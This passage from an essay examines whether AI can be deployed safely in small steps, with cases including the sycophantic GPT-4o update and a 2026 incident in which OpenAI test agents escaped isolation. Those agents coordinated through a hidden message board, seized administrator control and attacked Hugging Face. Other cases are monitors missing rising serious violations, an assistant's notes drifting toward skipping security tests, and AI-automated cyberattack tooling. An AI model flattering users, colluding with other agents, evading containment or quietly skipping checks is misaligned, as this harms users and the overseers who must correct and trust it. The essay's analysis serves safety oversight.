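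People still disagree about what triggered the crash. The exchange's operator disputed the role of the investor's program, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. Whatever started it, the programs amplified it by reacting to one another, and testing any one of them alone would probably not have shown this.

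The recovery is evidence for quick reversal. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and their price steadied and then rose. The safeguard could halt everyone at once because all trading in those contracts went through one exchange. AI agents that work for thousands of companies have no shared mechanism that could stop them all.

### Early-warning signals

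A system drifting towards a threshold may change its behaviour in measurable ways before it gets there. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews the evidence for this. A critical transition is an abrupt shift from one stable state to another, as when a clear lake turns murky. Before many such transitions, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

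Let *x* be how far a system is from its normal state, and suppose that a share α of any deviation remains after each period, while new random disturbances arrive with variance σ². Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = α*x*ₜ + disturbance, and the variance of *x* is σ²/(1 − α²).

The variance of *x* is 1.3 times that of the disturbances when α is 0.5, 5.3 times when α is 0.9, and about 50 times when α is 0.99. Slower recovery therefore makes the fluctuations larger and also makes each observation more like the one before.

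The cascade model gives a similar signal. At R = 0.5, a burst of faults shrinks to 1% of its original size after about seven rounds of copying, but at R = 0.9 it takes 44. The maker of the coding assistant might learn more by tracking how long such bursts last than by counting incidents.

Such signals have worked in the field. *Early warnings of regime shifts* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years. Statistical warning signs appeared in measurements of the lake's algae more than a year before the food web finished changing.

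The ecologists Boettiger and Hastings argued that the historical record makes these signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), they pointed out that researchers often test the method on systems already known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a system that sometimes flips purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and many of the runs that flipped showed the supposed warning signs. In *Tipping points* (2013), they stressed that some real transitions also come without warning. A sudden outside shock can tip a system before its recovery slows.

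For AI, the signals seem most useful when a company adds customers slowly and keeps detailed logs. They would help little if the company doubled the number of connections overnight. Ordinary variation is also a problem, since Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT fluctuated considerably even while the model stayed the same.

### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

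Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in cyberattacks that used AI since September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC described the rise in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November. Attackers were combining free hacking software with cheap open models (which anyone can download and run) or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked.

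The clearest numbers come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, in which Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counted companies' reports of data breaches caused by unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
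| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Breach reports grew by 29% from August to September. If they had kept growing at that rate, there would have been about 200 in the first 16 days of October, a quarter of the actual number. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) says companies reported 1,256 breaches in the whole previous fiscal year. It also says AI tools probably helped with many of the recent breaches.

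The figures probably exaggerate the rise in separate attacks. The Commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same event, so an attack on one supplier can produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes an attack on a single marketing service on 13 November that exposed data from about 2,200 companies, more than the total number of reports in the Commission's table. That attack came too late to affect the October figures, but a few smaller ones of the same kind could have raised them considerably.

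In a different count, reported in Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), Japanese companies had 193 incidents in October, up 138% from September. If this counts each attack once, attacks more than doubled while daily reports to the regulator rose fivefold. Multiple reports of the same attack would then explain much of the increase in reports, but a large rise would remain.

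### Cost, access and other explanations

A steady fall in the cost of attacks could cause a sudden rise in their number. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 1% chance of success and a successful one earns $5,000, so each attempt is worth $50 on average. An attacker who spends $60 per attempt loses money, but if the cost falls to $40, thousands of similar companies become worth attacking at about the same time.

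Stolen AI access can also fund further theft. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation, investigated by Amazon, in which hackers stole the keys to other people's AI accounts and used them to fund the search for more. Suppose each key buys $300 of AI use, an attack costs $30, and one attack in 12 yields another key. Each key then leads to about 0.83 new ones, and the operation eventually runs out of money. If the cost of an attack falls to $20, each key leads to 1.25 new ones, and the operation can grow without other funding.

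クラウド Watch (2026), in *広がるオープンソースAI攻撃ツール 1社あたり数十ドルの費用で高速攻撃*, put the charge for AI use at tens of dollars per target company. That is low, but a threshold explanation also needs evidence that the cost had recently fallen past a break-even point.

The evidence for an access threshold is better. Artex, a free program that directs AI models through every stage of a break-in, appeared in July according to Vehent's *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026), or in August according to Greig. Unrelated groups were using it within a few months. Sabin reported in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026) that one of them targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The FBI said that Artex let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that in some intrusions the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours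 after choosing a target.

Anthropic had reached a related conclusion from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The high-risk users now differed from the others in how well they organised AI systems to do the work, and no longer in technical skill. Artex does this organising for its users. It also saves skilled attackers time, which may be why groups linked to the Chinese state adopted it, so the access and cost explanations overlap.

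Better open models may also have contributed. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that these models were getting close to the best available. Vehent, a security engineer, argues that the Artex attacks relied on mid-tier models and familiar techniques, which matches the NCSC's account. Companies may also have looked harder for break-ins after seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. Some mass attacks need no AI. One group infected about 178 major websites in less than a day through a shared testing service, and there is no sign so far that it used AI.

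The spread of a free tool explains the timing best, and low running costs help explain the scale. Shared suppliers and double reporting probably explain much of the height of the Japanese peak. The monthly figures can't separate these causes, and six months of data before the jump is too little to test for early-warning signals.

The rise is a problem for a safety case whichever cause was largest, because a free program, like newly published instructions, can make a model more dangerous without any deployment step. Withdrawing the program may not help. Artex's author removed it from the public site, but the FBI found that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still spreading. The developer of an open model also can't stop attackers who run it on their own computers by closing their accounts.

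Observers may also watch the wrong quantity. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that on 3 November British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Both statements can be true because the attackers were using old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

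### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect fewer sudden changes of this kind. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

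If they are right, R will usually rise slowly. Companies, insurers and regulators will see small cascades first and have time to add checks, as American regulators did after the flash crash, when they introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. This argument is strong for hospitals and power stations but weaker for software companies, which adopt AI quickly and sell to everyone else. Average adoption can stay low while thousands of companies come to depend on the same supplier.

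Thresholds such as regulatory approval and product reliability hardly apply to criminals, who don't need either. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. But the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

The autumn attacks also give their view some support. The NCSC said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect. Institutions could therefore adapt with methods they already have, if they have the staff. But Sabin reported that some of the firms that companies call in after a break-in were turning cases away for lack of resources. These firms have a threshold too, because delays grow sharply as a team nears capacity. In a simple queue model with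 random arrivals, a team that is busy half the time takes on average twice as long to finish a case, including the wait, as the work itself requires. A team that is busy 90% of the time takes ten times as long, and if cases arrive faster than the team can close them, the backlog grows without limit.

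## Slow drift and warnings that are not acted on

A series of deployment steps can also end badly without any jump or threshold. Each step may change the risk only slightly, as the continuity assumption requires, but the changes may add up to a large one. Or the monitoring may work, but the people who receive the warning may decide to continue the deployment.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant releases an update every week and accepts any update that raises risk by no more than 1% over the previous version. If every update uses the whole allowance, the risk after *n* updates is 1.01ⁿ times the starting risk. It doubles after 70 updates, or about 16 months, and grows tenfold in about four and a half years, even though every update follows the company's rule.

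If the rule instead allowed a total rise of 5% over the first version, the company would have to reject the fifth such update. Comparing with the first version also makes drift much easier to detect. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in a failure. The company would need roughly 800 million conversations with each of the two versions to distinguish a 1% rise from chance, but only about 120,000 with each to detect that the rate has doubled since the first version. Seventy weekly comparisons, all done honestly, could therefore miss drift that a single comparison with the original would reveal. To make that comparison, the company has to keep the original and be able to run it on today's requests.

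Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease. They measured the share of sick patients that the software identified and the share of healthy people that it cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. Their simulated manufacturer kept submitting updates that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, switching the two measures each time. Each update meets the standard, but 20 in a row would lower both measures by 12.5 points.

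When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the version in use, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far kept the decline under control.

In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing them only with the first version, a fixed baseline, gave the worst results this time, about as bad as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still match the first. Comparing them with the version in use gave the best average performance.

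Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the software's purpose stayed the same, but an AI developer often can't assume this. The first coding assistant only made suggestions, so it has no rate of overnight accidents to compare with. To judge the move from suggestions to overnight work, the company needs a limit on the harm itself, such as the one in 10,000 yearly chance of destroying a customer's data, and it has to keep that limit the same when the product changes.

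### Medical devices cleared by similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared medical devices through chains of comparison for decades. Under its 510(k) pathway, a manufacturer may sell a new device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate, which may have been cleared in the same way. According to *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), nearly all medical devices in the United States take this route. The predicate may even be under a Class I recall, which the FDA reserves for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death.

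*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards to those of its predicate, so a flaw can pass from one generation to the next. The FDA has also interpreted equivalence loosely enough to clear significantly altered devices and some novel ones.

The chains can be very long. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* traces the ancestry of devices cleared in 2020 back to the earliest dates in the FDA's database. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. One of them, on sale since before 1976, has 183. The FDA's public summaries are missing for six of the 11, and those for the other five contain no clinical data.

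*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* covers 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 56 had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. The study gives this share as 44.1%, which evidently excludes some of the 156 devices. Of the recalled devices, 48.1% later served as predicates. MedTech Dive describes a second study, in which devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, perhaps because there had been more time to find the predicates' faults.

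A full review of every device would not necessarily work better. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) pathway, but that devices from the FDA's stricter process, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. The stricter process handles the riskiest devices, so this comparison isn't a fair test of either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that most of what regulators knew about 193 high-risk devices before approval had no significant association with later recalls. The study's researchers therefore stressed monitoring after release, as a supporter of incremental deployment would.

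Serious recalls are also uncommon. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of 3,194 devices cleared by similarity had a recall and 0.3% had a Class I recall. The pathway's specific weakness is that nobody has to check whether the first device in a chain was safe. The same weakness arises when an AI developer supports each safety case by citing the previous one.

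### Normalisation of deviance

People can also change what they consider acceptable without any rule telling them to. The best-known study of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In one of the booster rockets, hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber rings were meant to seal.

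Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings. The design allowed for no damage, so they treated it as a problem when they first found some after the second shuttle flight in 1981. They studied it, decided that the rings had enough margin, and flew again. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each safe return made that much damage seem normal. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

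Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers had followed their procedures and had not knowingly gambled with lives, and that each decision to accept some damage became the starting point for the next. The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of being destroyed on each flight would still survive 13 flights in a row about half the time.

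The launch was also a large step in temperature, about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any earlier launch. The night before, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised waiting because cold might keep the rings from sealing. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Some engineers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a safety case requires showing that it is safe.

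### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, involved both a drifting baseline and a warning that the company overruled. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

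The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial. But none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The trial couldn't make up for this, because it checked much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked the answers.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team set up a discussion channel about the problem. OpenAI had to weigh good test results and satisfied users against an impression nobody had quantified, and released the model.

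The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was therefore able to reverse the update within about five days of first releasing it, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

However, the rollback restored a version from late March that was also too sycophantic. Altman admitted at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Compared with the March version, the April update was a clear failure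 and the rollback a success, but that comparison leaves out the earlier drift, which the rollback did not undo.

OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how many people were affected. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't prove that sycophancy caused the crises, and not all of them involved the April version.

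Afterwards, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Fifteen months later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

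The agents communicated through an internal service that OpenAI had provided so that they could install software. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves a file of its own on the service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message there, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
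| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the tests and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service fail; responders discover the takeover and start to rebuild the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
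| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its agents' part in the attack |

OpenAI could have intervened at several points. A team saw the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to the tests that caused it, and the on-call staff let the tests continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. The staff may have thought the activity was normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

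On 5 July, the responders treated the takeover as a fault in the service. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator control, and rebuilt the service, which also erased the old messages. But OpenAI did not undo what the research model had learned while training during the weeks when the message board existed, and the model's agents had a new board running the day after the tests resumed.

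OpenAI used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

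*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The agents' behaviour had been getting worse for some time. When OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A monitor that weighted every case equally would have missed this. For example, if a model commits 1,000 minor violations a month while the serious ones go from 2 to 40, the total rises by less than 4%. The agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer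 systems more often, and training sometimes rewarded these attempts.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. In its technical report, it wrote that the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a shorter public account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

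Outsiders have been able to check only part of what happened. OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation, and nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the warnings in May, the company's safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They had more material than they could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack.

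The history of missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises this account for including none of the employees' reasoning and for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The omission matters more here, because the employees' reasoning on 27 June would show whether they lacked information or had become used to such behaviour.

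Afterwards, OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, removed the shared service from its test environments and isolated risky work more strictly. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. It is setting clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It has since made commitments about the pace of development. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

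### Systems that change during use

A system that learns from its users, or keeps notes from one session to the next, can drift between releases even if its developer changes nothing. The FDA traditionally avoided this problem by approving only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. Feng and colleagues designed their policies because the agency was considering whether to let manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time.

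Suppose the coding assistant keeps a file of notes on each customer. A programmer in a hurry tells it to skip a slow test, and the assistant notes that this customer doesn't mind skipping slow tests. A month later, it skips a test that checks how the program stores passwords. Nobody complains, and the assistant records that too. Six months after the company tested and released one assistant, it has 20,000 slightly different ones, none of which it has tested.

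Restoring last month's model wouldn't undo the change, because the old model would read the same notes. The company would have to restore old copies of the notes too, and customers would lose the useful things the assistant had learned about their projects. Many would object, which would make a rollback less likely.

Milder forms of this drift already occur. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. It has also acknowledged that safeguards can "degrade" over a long conversation, so behaviour can drift within a single chat. In the Hugging Face incident, the message board served as a shared memory. Each agent started without knowing what the others had done, but once it found the board, it could use what hundreds of them had discovered. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how it behaved after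 reading their messages.

To catch such drift, the company could test the notes together with the model. Each month it could copy the assistants of 300 randomly chosen customers, notes included, and give them the same tests that the original passed. If 1% of all the assistants had drifted badly, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a system that keeps retraining itself, the company would also need to save copies of the model regularly so that it could go back to an earlier version.

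### Whether the strategy worked

Supporters of incremental deployment can point out that both incidents came to light and led to repairs, which is how the strategy is supposed to work. Real use exposed the fault in GPT-4o within days. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and experts agree that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, is safer for vulnerable people. The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company, but it did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", responded by delaying its own research at significant cost. If nobody had run such tests until models were much more capable, the first escape might have been far worse.

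This is a good defence of learning from deployment, but it supports the safety argument less well, because that argument requires the developer to act before serious harm follows. In both cases, someone at OpenAI noticed a problem before the harm occurred, and the company went ahead. Better monitoring would probably have helped in July 2026. It would have made less difference in April 2025, because OpenAI already knew about the testers' doubts and decided the other evidence outweighed them.

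The lesson from the first incident was also too narrow to prevent the second. After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give more weight to informal warnings before a launch. That promise didn't cover the 2026 tests because they weren't a launch, even though the models involved were more dangerous than GPT-4o.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts goes further, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a safety case would. Whether the rule lasts will depend partly on how many false alarms staff must handle. If only one alert in 200 is serious, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5% of the time, and each harmless outcome will make the next alert easier to dismiss.

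## Rules that limit the size and speed of each step

If a company decides case by case whether a step is small, its judgement can drift along with its product, as NASA's did with the space shuttle's damaged O-rings. Several rules, some in force and some only proposed, settle the question beforehand by limiting how much a system may change before it needs another test, or by setting a minimum time between steps.

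### Retesting after a set increase in computing power

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured steps in effective computing power. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities each time this grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. As a safety margin, it wanted the tests to flag a model while its effective computing power was still a factor of six below the danger level.

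Suppose a model scores just below the alarm threshold. By the next test, its effective computing power may have grown fourfold, and another 1.5-fold increase would make it dangerous. The company has about four months before that point if inputs grow tenfold in 24 months, but only 16 days if they grow tenfold in three months.

Retesting of this kind supports the small-step premise because it measures the size of a step by the increase in computing power. However, it relies on abilities growing smoothly with computing power, and it misses steps that use no extra computing power, such as giving the coding assistant write access.

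Anthropic loosened the rule in October 2024. A full assessment was then due when automated tests in the dangerous fields showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. In 2026 the company moved to periodic risk reports, which argue that the risk from its current models is low. Such an argument can draw on more evidence than a measure of computing power, but someone has to check it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support it.

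Margins are also hard to respect in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

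A margin supports the detection premise by leaving room for late discovery, and it can absorb a modest break in continuity. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in hacking, so a margin of six months' progress would have been too small. A margin also works only if the company treats the early threshold as a reason to act. Staff who debate whether 1.97 is less than 2 are treating that threshold as another limit to stay under.

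### Models similar to one already assessed

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, puts the small-step premise into something close to legal form. It allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In particular, the developer need not bring in independent outside evaluators. The comparison is made separately for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, and has three conditions:

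1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. On current lightweight benchmarks for the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, although the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, permissions or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

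The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment, and the developer must know it well. On a plain reading, a model that received the lighter treatment can't serve as the reference for the next one. Every new model would therefore be compared directly with a fully assessed one, which would prevent the long chains of comparison that developed among surgical meshes.

Giving the assistant write access would fail the third condition, because it changes the assistant's permissions. Most new frontier models would probably fail the second, since companies build them to score higher. The exemption is therefore likely to help mainly smaller, cheaper or lightly revised versions. It relies on the record and small-step premises, and it also assumes continuity within "minor gains". The benchmarks are a weak point, as they were with the sycophantic GPT-4o, because comparing scores can reveal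 only the faults that the benchmarks measure.

### The gap between internal and public models

Rules that apply only at release miss internal deployment, including the use of models that a company never releases at all.

Anthropic gave METR's staff unusual access to its internal work for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could publish their main conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the chief conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

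METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

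In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton used a chart from METR's report to compare Anthropic's best public model with the best one that most of its employees could use. From late February to late September 2026, the internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average. Anthropic's models used to gain 15 or 16 points a year, so a 5-point lead would once have been nearly four months of progress. At 1.9 times that pace, it is about two months.

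A small public step can hide a large internal one. Suppose the maker of the coding assistant releases a version every three months, each two points better than the last, while its internal models gain four points in the same time. If the staff get a new internal model only twice a year, each internal step is eight points, while outsiders see only steps of two. If the internal model starts two points ahead of the public one, it is ten points ahead after a year. The company can truthfully cite the experience of 20,000 programmers, but they used a model ten points weaker than the one that now writes its monitoring software.

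The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. When progress speeds up, the same delay before release produces a larger difference in ability. Public release also takes a lot of work that internal research doesn't need, including misuse filters, user interfaces, legal review and training for tasks such as slide design. A company that expects to earn most of its money from superintelligence will be reluctant to spend time on this work. It may also fear that a visibly better model will provoke the government or the public.

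### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation, one of which applies directly to the internal step. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

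Amodei wanted to draw a line somewhere in the middle of a range of activities. He does not object to AI companies using models to write code that filters training data, which they have done for years. At the far end of the range, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. No model can do this yet, but he thinks one may be able to soon.

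Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company may lengthen the period. Anthropic will have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which may be difficult. If safety research resembles capabilities research as closely as Rohin Shah thinks, a model doing permitted safety work could also improve its successor.

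A wait mainly helps with detection and reversal. It gives testers time to find a fault before the model has written part of its successor and before hundreds of researchers rely on it. It would do less against a patient system of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which could behave perfectly for 90 days.

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also leaves a loophole. If a gain of three points on some index counts as significant, a company could improve its model by two points at a time and never wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026), a more detailed proposal published about three weeks before Amodei's, mostly closes this loophole. Its rule applies to a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The two-point gains would therefore add up, and the second would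 trigger the rule.

Under Anna Wang's rule, a developer regularly saves versions of the model during training and sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. Nobody may then use that version internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since faults that involve many agents, long tasks or memory take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model already causing damage. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would pay a penalty.

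The hash solves part of the enforcement problem, because the developer can't test one model and deploy a slightly different one under the same name. But it does not show whether anyone used the model during the wait. To check that, an auditor would need access to the company's computing records, or people inside the company. Amodei's proposals include inside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

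OpenAI's August 2026 measures depended on a condition instead of a fixed period. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased Astra had critical hacking abilities as its safety framework defines them. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it had decided to pace its work because of the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra.

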